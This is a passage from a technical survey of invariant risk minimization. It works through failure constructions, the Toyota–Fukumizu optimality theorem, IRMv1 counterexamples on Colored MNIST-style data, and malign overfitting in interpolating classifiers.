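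*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives the same warning, based on a theorem about IRMv1. If the training environments are very similar and environmental features allow a low enough training loss, the gradient penalty can be small in training but large in the test environments. In the example, the squared gradient of ERM is negligible in training and about 8,100 at the test mean near $-3b$. The ball construction is therefore most informative when ERM has a visibly larger penalty, because a user might then take the ball predictor's small penalty as a sign of success.

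*Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021) gives a second version of the construction with a much larger gain. It leaves out the balls of one training environment $i$ and chooses the optimal classifier for that environment given all the hidden variables. The gradient is then exactly zero in environment $i$ and remains exponentially small in the others. Because the predictor now uses environmental features on all the data from environment $i$, the gain in average risk is of order $1/E$ instead of $p$.

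For this version, the means must satisfy conditions on their lengths and angles, and $\mu_i$ must lie at least $2\sqrt{2d_e}$ from every other training mean. With $d_e = 100$ this distance is about 28, twice the typical distance between means in the example, so one environment has to be an outlier. When the conditions hold, the optimal invariant predictor clearly does not minimise the penalised objective, even for very large $\lambda$.

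The contrast between $p$ and $p^2$ is an instance of a more general weakness of penalties. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a model in which the coefficient of a single feature is a product of two parameters, $\beta = v\theta$, with weight decay of strength $\kappa$ on both. If $a$ is the strength of the feature's signal, $m$ the curvature of the loss and $s$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment, training ends at

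$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big\{|a| - \sqrt{\kappa(\kappa + \lambda_2 s)},\ 0\big\}}{m + \lambda_4 s}.$$

The weight $\lambda_2$ multiplies a penalty on $v^2$, which is proportional to $|\beta|$ when $\beta$ is small, and $\lambda_4$ multiplies a penalty on $\beta^2$. With $a = m = s = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, setting $\lambda_2$ to 9.9 removes the feature entirely. Setting $\lambda_4$ to 99 shrinks $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.009, but no finite $\lambda_4$ brings it to zero, because the gain from using a little of the feature is proportional to $\beta$, while the penalty is proportional to $\beta^2$.

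The gradient penalty is ineffective against the ball predictor in the same way, with $p$ in place of $\beta$. A first-order penalty would be stronger, but the version that Wang, He and Cui study assumes we already know how sensitive each feature is to the environment, and they note that finitely many training environments do not determine that sensitivity.

### Existence, training and the choice of featurizer

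The existence proof does not show which predictor training will find. With a finite data set, the data may not even be enough to distinguish the ball predictor from the optimal invariant predictor. The probability that a training set of 100,000 examples contains an input outside the balls is at most 37%, and about one in a thousand when calculated from the exact tail. If the set contains no such input, the two predictors have identical losses and penalties. In their conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues called the two "totally indistinguishable" given only a number of samples polynomial in the dimension.

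Because of this tie, the training objective does not favour the ball predictor, although the tie is usually read as bad news for IRM. Which of the two predictors training finds depends on the architecture and the optimiser, and the theorem models neither.

The featurizer looks contrived because it jumps at the surface of each ball and has to encode the positions of 200 means in 100 dimensions, or 20,000 numbers. To remove the jump, the featurizer can output $(z_c,\ s(z_e)\,z_e)$, where $s$ is zero inside the balls and rises smoothly to 1 in a thin layer around them. The environmental features are still zero inside the balls and no larger than before outside, so the penalty is still of order $p^2$. The failure at distant test means is also unaffected, apart from a slightly larger radius. If $f$ has a continuous inverse, the new featurizer is a continuous function of the input.

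The 20,000 numbers are not essential either, at least in the example. Two balls of radius 20 around $b$ and $-b$ contain all but a few training inputs per ten million in every environment, and the test mean near $-3b$ lies far outside them. The featurizer can then follow the rule "ignore $z_e$ unless it looks unusual". Only a tight restriction on the featurizer would exclude this rule and still allow a function as complicated as the inverse of $f$. However, the genuinely invariant featurizer is simpler still, because it needs no test for unusual values. A training method that favours the simplest of several equally good featurizers would therefore choose it over this rule.

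The number of environmental features matters in a different way than in the linear case. With a single environmental feature and unit noise, an interval of half-width 5 around each class mean contains all but one input in a million. Nine well-placed environments, with two intervals each, then cover every value from $-90$ to $90$, and no ball predictor can hide in between. With 100 environmental features and balls of radius 14.1, covering all points up to a distance of 90 from the origin takes at least

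$$\Big(\frac{90}{14.1}\Big)^{100} \approx 10^{80}$$

balls. A linear count of environments has become an exponential one. The estimate assumes that the environmental features can vary independently in all 100 directions. If the environments of the real world differ along only a few directions, the relevant dimension is smaller.

Theorem 6.1 does not cover predictors that are feasible in the original IRM problem. The ball predictor is not known to be one, because its penalty is small but not zero. The order of limits also matters. For a fixed $\lambda$, a large enough $d_e$ favours the ball predictor, but as $\lambda$ goes to infinity with everything else fixed, any predictor with a non-zero penalty loses to the optimal invariant one.

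Exactness alone need not solve the problem. If the final classifier is linear in $k$ features, its optimality amounts to $k+1$ numerical equations per environment, each an average over the whole distribution, and an unrestricted featurizer has infinitely many degrees of freedom to satisfy them. Invariance of the full label distribution given the features is a much stronger requirement, because it must hold at every feature value, however rare. Under this requirement and several further conditions, Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for continuous featurizers. Their result is compatible with Theorem 6.1 because the ball predictor meets the requirement only approximately.

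### REx and other objectives

Three of the four claims do not involve the IRM penalty, so they hold for any objective, and only the first needs a new argument for REx. The ball predictor agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on all but a fraction $p$ of each environment, and the optimal invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment. The ball predictor's error rates therefore lie within a range of width $p$, so their variance is at most $p^2/4$. This bound can then be compared with a gain of order $p$, as before.

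Rosenfeld and colleagues say the argument gives "similar results" for other objectives, but this depends on the form of the penalty. One variant of REx penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of their variance. The bound on the penalty is then $p/2$, which is of the same order as the gain. In the example, using ERM outside the balls lowers the error rate by at most $0.159\,p$, so the bound guarantees a better objective value for the ball predictor only when the penalty weight is below about 0.32, however large $d_e$ is. The penalty may be smaller than its bound, because all environments in the example have nearly the same fraction of inputs outside the balls, but the general argument no longer applies to large penalty weights.

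### Does IRM "fundamentally" fail to improve on ERM?

The paper's abstract concludes that in this setting IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve" over ERM. Theorem 6.1 is not enough to establish this. Rosenfeld and colleagues would have to prove that the predictors IRM training produces, or at least most of those with a near-minimal objective, rely on environmental features. The theorem shows only that one such predictor exists, and training could instead produce the optimal invariant predictor, which has almost the same objective. Even the ball predictor improves on ERM in some environments. When a training mean is exactly reversed, it is right 84.1% of the time, while ERM is always wrong.

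In support, they argue that if the training environments cover the space of possible environments, IRM is unnecessary because ERM or distributionally robust optimisation (which minimises the largest training risk) would do as well, and that if they do not cover it, IRM offers no protection. The first half is sound for distributionally robust optimisation, since the worst training environment is then close to the worst possible one. It is less clear for ERM, because the average risk can be low even when the risk is high in a few environments. The second half assumes that IRM cannot help where it has no guarantee, which does not follow.

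The wording in the talk was more careful. Rosenfeld and colleagues said that even if one could solve these objectives, "there is no reason to believe" that the resulting features are more useful than those of ERM. The theorem supports this statement well for an unrestricted featurizer and a finite penalty, if "reason" means one that follows from the objective alone. A correct predictor and a disastrous one can both have a small penalty and a good training loss, even with more than $d_e$ environments.

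The same objection applies to any method that evaluates an unrestricted featurizer only by averages over the training distributions, including methods that match feature distributions within classes. With the ball predictor's features, the distributions within each class agree across environments up to events of probability $p$, just as the risks do. A guarantee for the non-linear case must therefore add a restriction that the Gaussian model with an arbitrary $f$ lacks. In the talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested limiting the complexity of $\Phi$, but left open whether that would be enough.

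## When exact invariance does minimise worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem is the main positive result for IRM with non-linear featurizers. It allows any continuous featurizer and does not require a linear relation or Gaussian data. However, it assumes that the training environments are enough to reveal every featurizer that would fail in other environments.

### The environments and the theorem

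The input has two observed blocks, $X = (X_1, X_2)$, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ real coordinates. For the cow problem, $X_1$ could be measurements of the animal's shape and $X_2$ measurements of the background. Toyota and Fukumizu take their set of environments from a 2018 paper by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}} = \{\text{all distributions of } (X_1, X_2, Y) \text{ with } p(y \mid X_1) = p^I(y \mid X_1)\},$$

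where $p^I$ is one fixed conditional distribution. Everything else may change. An environment may concentrate on a single value of $X_1$, and $X_2$ may depend on the label in any way.

A featurizer counts as invariant here if the whole distribution $p(y \mid \Phi(x))$ is the same in every environment, which is the strictest of the usual definitions. Training minimises the sum of the training risks over all continuous classifiers $w$ and all continuous featurizers $\Phi$ that are invariant on the training environments. For the squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

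- *Matching.* Every continuous featurizer that is invariant on the training environments is invariant on all of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.
- *Coverage.* The training data together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- *Room.* The feature space has more dimensions than $X_1$. (The proof needs only as many.)
- *Continuity.* The density $p^I(y \mid x_1)$ is continuous in both arguments.

Under these conditions, every solution of the training problem minimises the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. A second theorem, for classification with the cross-entropy loss, replaces continuity with *label uncertainty*, which means that at least two labels have positive probability at every value of $X_1$. The argument still needs the label probabilities to vary continuously with $X_1$, because otherwise no continuous classifier could reproduce them.

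### How the proof works

The first step is to show that a featurizer invariant on all of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ must ignore $X_2$. Suppose a blurred silhouette could be either a cow or a camel, and $\Phi$ gives different outputs for it on grass and on sand. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains an environment in which every picture shows this silhouette, with grass behind each cow and sand behind each camel, and another with the backgrounds swapped. The output for the silhouette on grass always corresponds to a cow in the first environment and a camel in the second, so $\Phi$ is not invariant.

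This argument fails if the silhouette determines the label. No camel would then have that silhouette, so the silhouette would never appear on grass in the swapped environment, and the two environments would not contradict each other. Classification therefore needs label uncertainty. In regression, the continuous density provides this uncertainty because it guarantees a range of label values with probability strictly between 0 and 1. Any amount of uncertainty is enough for the theorem.

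The conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$ minimises the worst-case squared error over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Given any environment, keeping the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $Y$ but drawing $X_2$ independently of both gives another environment in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. In the new environment $X_2$ does not help predict $Y$, so no predictor $g$ has lower risk there than the conditional mean. The conditional mean has the same risk in both environments, so its worst-case risk is no higher than that of $g$.

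The matching condition restricts training to functions of $X_1$. The condition on room ensures that the feature space can hold $X_1$, so the conditional mean is available to training. A continuous function that differs from the conditional mean at some point also differs from it on a neighbourhood of that point. Coverage ensures that some training environment has data in that neighbourhood, so the function has a higher training risk than the conditional mean.

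The proof shows that the trained predictor equals the label distribution given $X_1$ at every value of $X_1$, which is stronger than the worst-case optimality stated in the theorem. Worst-case optimality is a weak property over such a large set of environments. If some value of $X_1$ leaves a binary label at 50:50, an environment may contain only that value, and every predictor then has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A predictor that always answers "50%" has exactly this loss in every environment, so it is also worst-case optimal, but the proof rules it out as the trained predictor.

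### The matching condition

Most of the conditions are mild. The user chooses the size of the feature space, and a single Gaussian environment covers all values of $X_1$, at least with unlimited data. The exception is the matching condition, which extends the conclusion from the training environments to the unseen ones. It replaces the "nonlinear general position" assumption that Arjovsky and colleagues could not formulate in 2019. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that the matching condition does not hold in general, that sufficient conditions for it in their setting are unknown, and that every invariance-based method shares this problem. Their description of the result as "a solid foundation" for using IRM on a broad range of problems is therefore too generous.

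The large size of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ makes the proof easy but the matching condition hard to satisfy. As the set grows, fewer featurizers are invariant on all of it, so the training environments have to exclude more of them. For example, an invariant featurizer cannot discard anything in $X_1$ that bears on the label. If it merged two silhouettes with different probabilities of being a cow, the probability of a cow given the merged value would change in an environment that contained only one of them. The constant featurizer is therefore not invariant on $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. It is invariant on the training environments whenever they all have the same proportion of cows, so the matching condition fails in that case.

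This failure is harmless because the proof uses the matching condition only to conclude that the trained featurizer ignores $X_2$. That conclusion also follows from the weaker condition that no continuous featurizer that is invariant in training uses $X_2$.

Later work gives conditions of this kind for narrower classes of featurizer. The heterogeneity condition of Gu and colleagues covers featurizers that keep or drop whole observed columns. They add that knowing the form of the relation, for example that it is linear or additive, can relax the condition, sometimes so far that one environment is enough. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also deals with sets of observed columns. Its conditions are that omitting a true column or adding a misleading one breaks the invariance, and that misleading columns cannot exactly compensate for an omitted true one.

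*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows that too few environments can leave more than one invariant set of columns. In three simulated problems with two columns and 200 examples per environment, two sets are invariant when there are only two environments. In one problem, these are the first column alone and both columns together, and the estimated probabilities have a peak at each. Adding a third environment leaves only one invariant set.

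*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that, for linear projections of the input, sufficiently diverse environments uniquely determine the invariant subspace, but it assumes a linear-Gaussian model. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) gives conditions for worst-case optimality over all environments, but it treats the training environments as a basis that represents the rest, which again assumes the link between seen and unseen environments. None of these results covers arbitrary continuous featurizers.

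### Why the failure theorem does not contradict it

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a predictor can nearly satisfy the IRM penalty in training and still fail in distant environments. Toyota and Fukumizu reach the opposite conclusion, possibly because they require exact rather than approximate invariance, use continuous rather than arbitrary featurizers, and assume the matching condition rather than a finite list of Gaussian environments.

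Requiring exact invariance excludes the ball predictor. Outside the balls, its featurizer passes on $z_e$, which contributes $2\mu_e \cdot z_e$ to the log-odds of the label. This contribution differs between environments, so the label distribution given the features differs too, although only on a tiny fraction of the data. Requiring continuity alone does not exclude the predictor, because its smoothed version fails in the same way.

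Exactness and continuity together are still not enough. The following example is not in either paper, but one can check it directly. Take the Gaussian model with balanced labels, one invariant feature with $\mu_c = \sigma_c = 1$, and one environmental feature with variance 1. The training environments have $\mu_e = 2$, $10$ and $18$. With a linear featurizer, two of them would be enough to exclude the environmental feature. Now consider the featurizer

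$$\Phi = \big(z_c,\ t\big), \qquad t = \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{4} z_e\big).$$

The sine repeats every 8 units, and the training means are 8 apart. Writing $z_e = y\mu_e + \xi$ with standard normal noise $\xi$ gives

$$t = y\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{4}\xi\big)$$

in all three environments. The distribution of $t$ within each class is exactly the same in each of them, and hence so is $p(y \mid z_c, t)$. Further environments with means 26, 34 and so on would change nothing. The table compares the best classifier on $(z_c, t)$ with the optimal invariant predictor and with ERM on both hidden variables.

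| Environmental mean | Optimal invariant predictor | Best classifier on $(z_c, t)$ | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 84.1% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| 10 or 18 (training) | 84.1% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 6 (new) | 84.1% | 18% | 100% |
| $-2$ (new) | 84.1% | 18% | 9% |

The sine-based predictor satisfies the exact constraint and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so the solution of the IRM problem uses $z_e$. The sine-based predictor fails even at a mean of 6, in the middle of the training range, where ERM is almost perfect. All the conditions of the classification theorem hold except matching. Reducing the feature space to one dimension would not help, because the predicted probability can serve as the single feature and is just as invariant.

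The equal spacing of the means keeps the formula short, but it is not essential. Let $p_{e,y}$ be the density of $z_e$ in environment $e$ and class $y$, which makes $2E$ densities in all. Choose points $c_1, \dots, c_m$, let a small interval grow around each $c_i$ at rate $r_i$, and let the new feature be higher the earlier an interval reaches $z_e$ (and zero if none does). Its distribution within each class is the same in all training environments if, from the start,

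$$\sum_{i} r_i\, p_{e,y}(c_i) = v_y \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and } y,$$

with one number $v_y$ per class, and if the rates adjust to keep the balance as the intervals grow. Positive rates exist for $v_{+1} = v_{-1} = 1$ because every density integrates to 1. If the densities are continuous and linearly independent, as Gaussian densities with different means are, positive rates also exist when $v_{+1}$ and $v_{-1}$ differ slightly. The feature is then continuous, exactly invariant in training, and informative about the label.

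In this Gaussian model, therefore, no finite set of environments with distinct class means meets even the weaker version of the matching condition. The argument doesn't show that the damage is always large, because with many environments the surviving feature may carry very little information.

It also relies on the label taking finitely many values, because each value adds a condition for every environment. But similar examples to the sine one exist for regression. If $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise plus a shift of 0, 8 or 16, then $X_2$ modulo 8 has the same relation to $Y$ in all three environments, but a shift of 4 changes that relation.

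Infinitely many environments can rule out every function of $z_e$ alone that is both invariant and informative about the label. This happens when the training means fill an interval, however short. Gaussian probabilities are analytic functions of the mean, so an invariance that holds throughout the interval also holds at every other mean, including zero, where $z_e$ is unrelated to the label.

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem assumes that the training environments exclude every misleading featurizer, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem concerns a finite list of environments that cannot exclude them all. Requiring exact invariance rules out the particular featurizer that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed, but such a list can still leave other misleading featurizers.

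### From observed blocks to hidden variables

In the theorem, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are parts of the input, whereas in a photograph they are hidden. Suppose that $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ is continuous and injective and its inverse is continuous on the set of possible inputs. Each continuous featurizer $\Phi$ of the input then corresponds to exactly one continuous function of the hidden variables, $\Phi \circ f$, which gives the same output on every example. Training on $x$ is therefore equivalent to training on $(z_c, z_e)$. If the hidden variables satisfy the conditions of the theorem, with $z_c$ as $X_1$ and $z_e$ as $X_2$, the solution is the best predictor based on $z_c$, and the learner does not need to know $f$ or $z_c$.

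This is an inference from the theorem, not a published result. Toyota and Fukumizu list invariances more complex than a projection onto some of the coordinates as an open problem. The inference covers only those that become a projection after a continuous change of coordinates. It also requires that $f$ is the same in every environment and that the observation has no noise. If noise can make two different hidden states produce the same picture, no function of the picture recovers $z_c$ exactly.

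Requiring $f$ to have a continuous inverse is a real restriction when there are more pixels than hidden variables. For example, a curve shaped like the figure 6 can come arbitrarily close to itself without touching, so two nearly identical inputs can come from very different hidden values. If the two numbers are equal, a continuous injective $f$ on the whole space always has a continuous inverse.

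Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove a related statement for an injective, possibly non-linear observation map. The label is a function $h$ of the hidden variables plus independent noise, and it does not influence them. The environments are all possible interventions that fix every hidden variable at a chosen value. In the environment that fixes them at $a$, a predictor $g$ has the expected squared error

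$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \big(h(a) - g(f(a))\big)^2.$$

An error at any possible input therefore raises the worst-case risk above the noise variance, so a predictor that minimises this risk must equal $h \circ f^{-1}$ on every possible input. The proof does not require continuity, but it uses a separate environment for every value of the hidden variables. It identifies the best predictor and does not show that training on a few environments would find it.

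Bing and colleagues also prove that this does not identify the hidden variables themselves. One can apply any invertible map to them and undo it in the final predictor without changing any prediction, since predictions depend only on the combined function.

However, changing coordinates does not weaken the matching condition. If $f$ has a continuous inverse, then $\sin(\pi z_e/4)$ is a continuous function of the pixels that a network can compute, and it is as invariant on the training environments as before. Bing and colleagues likewise note that with finitely many environments, generalising beyond the training data requires strong assumptions about the functions involved, and they propose to continue with linear observation maps.

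## The practical penalty and finite data

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem assumes exact invariance and unlimited data. In practice, people use IRMv1 on finite samples, and its penalty only tests whether rescaling all the predictions would lower the risk. Either the weaker penalty or the finite samples can invalidate a guarantee, even in a problem with only four possible inputs.

### Colored MNIST and the two-bit environments

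Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRMv1 on *Colored MNIST*, a variant of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that recognises every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour usually matches the label in training but rarely does in the test environment.

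The two-sign problem of Kamath and colleagues, used earlier to compare a constant predictor with ERM, is an abstract version of this task. In its general form, the balanced label $Y = \pm1$ gives rise to the two signs

$$X_1 = Y\cdot\mathrm{Rad}(\alpha), \qquad X_2 = Y\cdot\mathrm{Rad}(\beta_e),$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}(\delta)$ is $-1$ with probability $\delta$ and $+1$ otherwise. $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape, which disagrees with the label with the same probability $\alpha$ in every environment. $X_2$ stands for the colour, whose probability of disagreement $\beta_e$ depends on the environment. Colored MNIST corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$ in training and $0.9$ in the test environment. In that case, the IRMv1 condition selects the predictor based on shape, as it should.

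### A non-invariant predictor that passes the test

Now let $\alpha = 0.1$, with $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$ in training. The problem looks easier than before, because shape is now the more reliable predictor of the label in both environments.

Consider predictors of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ under the squared loss. Write $a = 1-2\alpha = 0.8$ for the correlation of shape with the label, and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$ for that of colour, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Rescaling $f$ does not help in environment $e$ if $\mathbb{E}_e[(f-Y)f] = 0$, that is, if

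$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, and then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.331.$$

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, contributed this calculation. It gives four predictors that pass: zero, the shape-based $0.8X_1$, and two that use colour. Of these, $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ has the lowest training loss, so it minimises the IRM objective.

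| Predictor | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, about $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM, $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight, $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 thus does worse than ERM in the test environment. As the penalty weight rises from zero, its solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the one in the third row, so a stronger penalty makes it rely *more* on colour. This worsens the predicted values but not the decisions, since the first three predictors all have the same sign as $X_1$ and are right 90% of the time in every environment.

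The false solution passes because two errors cancel. When shape and colour both point to $+1$, the predictor outputs 0.956, but the mean label is only 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$, it outputs 0.294, but the mean label is 0.385 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The first output is slightly too high on common inputs and the second is much too low on rare ones, so rescaling them together cannot improve both. The full constraint compares each output with its mean label separately, and it rejects this predictor because those means differ between environments.

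More environments of the same kind would not rule out any of the four predictors that pass the IRMv1 test. For a given predictor, the derivative in the test is a linear function of $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, it is zero at all of them. Extra environments can change only how the four predictors rank by training loss. The false predictor has the lowest loss when the average $\beta_e$ is below about 0.29, and the shape-based one has the lowest loss when the average is between 0.29 and 0.71.

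The false solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, which means $\alpha < 0.146$ or $\alpha > 0.854$. The original Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, which is outside these ranges. With the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues find the same failure for $\alpha < 0.077$.

REx gets this example right. A linear combination of the two signs has equal risk in both environments only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a$, and the best such combination is $0.8X_1$. So IRMv1 fails here because its test is narrow, not because the training data lack information.

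The choice of constraint also affects whether invariance carries over to unseen environments. Kamath and colleagues study families of environments whose probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters, so the functions' values on any small region determine them everywhere. With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two training environments are enough for the full constraint, because whatever is invariant on those two is invariant on the whole family. For the IRMv1 condition, their proof requires a continuum of training environments. With infinitely many possible inputs, it requires a continuum for both constraints.

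They also trained small neural networks on the pictures, 100 times per method with random settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original problem, but the two had about the same test loss on the version with $\alpha = 0.1$. IRMv1 therefore lost its advantage, as the calculation suggests, but did no worse than ERM. Exact agreement with the calculation was not expected, because a trained network does not read digits perfectly and may not minimise the objective.

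### The right invariance and the wrong predictor

The full constraint can also lead to a poor choice, as in the earlier counterexample where IRM may prefer $0.3X_2$ to the safer $0.3X_1$. Almost any two training environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors there, so the poor choice is not caused by having too few environments.

The reason is that an invariant relation can be useful more often in one environment than in another. $X_2$ takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and it is zero with probability $\tfrac13 + 2\theta$. When it is zero, the prediction is zero and the loss is 0.5. Otherwise the loss averages 0.455. The overall loss is therefore

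$$0.5\,\big(\tfrac13 + 2\theta\big) + 0.455\,\big(\tfrac23 - 2\theta\big) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta.$$

If $X_2$ is rarely zero in the training environments, it looks like the better feature. But as $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and so gives almost no information about the label, even though the relation between them is as reliable as before.

One could require the *joint* distribution of the label and the features to be the same in every environment. The loss would then be the same in every environment, and IRM would choose $X_1$. But no featurizer can meet this requirement when class proportions differ between environments, and in other problems only a constant featurizer can. REx would also prefer $X_1$ to $X_2$ here if its penalty is large enough. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the possible environments.

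### Sampling noise

With finite data, the constraint applies to observed frequencies instead of true probabilities. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments that have $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e = 0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.3$. With these exact values, both the full constraint and the IRMv1 condition lead to the shape-based predictor. They then change $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ slightly, to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$. Errors of about 0.005 are typical of samples with several thousand pictures. With the changed values, only the zero predictor passes the IRMv1 test in all three environments.

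A finite penalty weight makes this less severe. For small and moderate $\lambda$, IRMv1 gives nearly the same solution on the altered environments as on the exact ones, but beyond some value of $\lambda$ the solution jumps to zero. So $\lambda$ has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour without letting noise push the solution to zero. With more data, $\lambda$ can be larger. If it grows slowly enough as the sample grows, the solution may approach the one for unlimited data, though Kamath and colleagues do not prove this or give a rate. Even then, the limit is the solution of the IRMv1 condition, and in the previous example that solution used colour.

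They suggest relaxing the full constraint instead, so that the classifier only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk in each environment. They left open how to train a neural network this way.

### Models that fit the training data perfectly

Large neural networks can often *interpolate* their training data, meaning that they fit every example. If the output equals the label on every training example, the squared loss and its derivative are zero in every environment, and so is the variance of the risks. IRMv1 and REx therefore assign zero penalty to every interpolating network, including one that recognises cows by the grass and has memorised the exceptions. With the logistic loss, the penalties are not exactly zero, but they shrink as the network becomes more confident.

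A better rule for choosing among interpolating models might seem to solve this. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some problems no such rule exists. Their model of the data is linear:

$$x \mid y \ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\big(y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big),$$

with balanced labels $y = \pm1$. The vector $\mu_c$ carries the invariant signal. The vector $\mu_s$, at right angles to it, carries the environmental signal, and environments differ only in the number $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. There are two training environments, with $\theta_1 = 1$ and some smaller $\theta_2$, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples. The input has more dimensions $d$ than there are examples in total, $N = N_1 + N_2$. The goal is a low *robust error*, the highest error rate over all $\theta$.

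With unlimited data, this would be an easy case of the linear theory. There is one environmental direction and the variances are equal, so two environments are enough. The difficulty comes entirely from having a finite sample.

A linear classifier with coefficients $w$ separates the data with *normalised margin* $\gamma$ if

$$\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|} > \gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{d} \quad \text{for every training example } i.$$

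For any sample sizes above 65 and any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, the theorem states that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension with three properties:

1. A two-stage algorithm reaches a robust error below any chosen target, with probability at least 99%.
2. Simply averaging the vectors $y_ix_i$ gives a classifier that separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, again with probability at least 99%.
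3. If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any learning rule that separates the data with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%.

The theorem requires $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$, so the environmental signal must not be too strongly reversed in the second environment.

### Why interpolation needs the environmental signal

The proof of the third claim starts with the error rate in an environment,

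$$\text{error}(\theta) = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\; w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as a positive $w\cdot\mu_c$, the numerator is zero or negative at $\theta = -1$, and the error there is at least 50%. It remains to show that every interpolating classifier has this property.

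The learner knows nothing about $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ beyond what the examples reveal. In a high-dimensional space, any part of $w$ outside the span of the examples is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to both signals. So one can write $w = \sum_i \beta_i\,y_ix_i$, with one weight $\beta_i$ per example, and obtain approximately

$$w\cdot\mu_c \approx \|\mu_c\|^2 \sum_{i}\beta_i, \qquad w\cdot\mu_s \approx \|\mu_s\|^2\Big(\sum_{i \in 1}\beta_i + \theta_2\sum_{i\in 2}\beta_i\Big),$$

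where the last two sums run over the examples of the first and the second environment.

The noise vectors of different examples are also nearly perpendicular to one another, and both signals are weak compared with the noise. The classifier therefore gets example $i$ right mainly through that example's own term, for which $\beta_i$ has to be positive. Removing the environmental signal when $\theta_2 > 0$ would require the weights in one environment to add up to a negative number, and many of its examples would then end up on the wrong side. With a margin on every example, the ratio of $w\cdot\mu_s$ to $w\cdot\mu_c$ is at least of the order

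$$\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2}{\|\mu_c\|^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{N_2}},$$

which exceeds 1 when the environmental signal is strong enough relative to the invariant one.

The vector $\mu_c$ gives a robust interpolating classifier, because it separates the data and ignores the environmental signal. But other classifiers fit the sample with a similar or larger margin, and no algorithm can reliably tell $\mu_c$ apart from them with this amount of data.

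### The two-stage remedy

Wald and colleagues' algorithm avoids interpolating the training data. The first stage uses half of the data to fit a simple classifier to each environment. The second stage uses the other half to choose weights for combining these classifiers, so that the combined classifier satisfies an invariance constraint, such as each class having the same error rate in every environment.

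The data model makes it clear why this can work. Averaging $y_ix_i$ in each environment gives, apart from noise,

$$w_1 \approx \mu_c + \mu_s, \qquad w_2 \approx \mu_c + \theta_2\,\mu_s,$$

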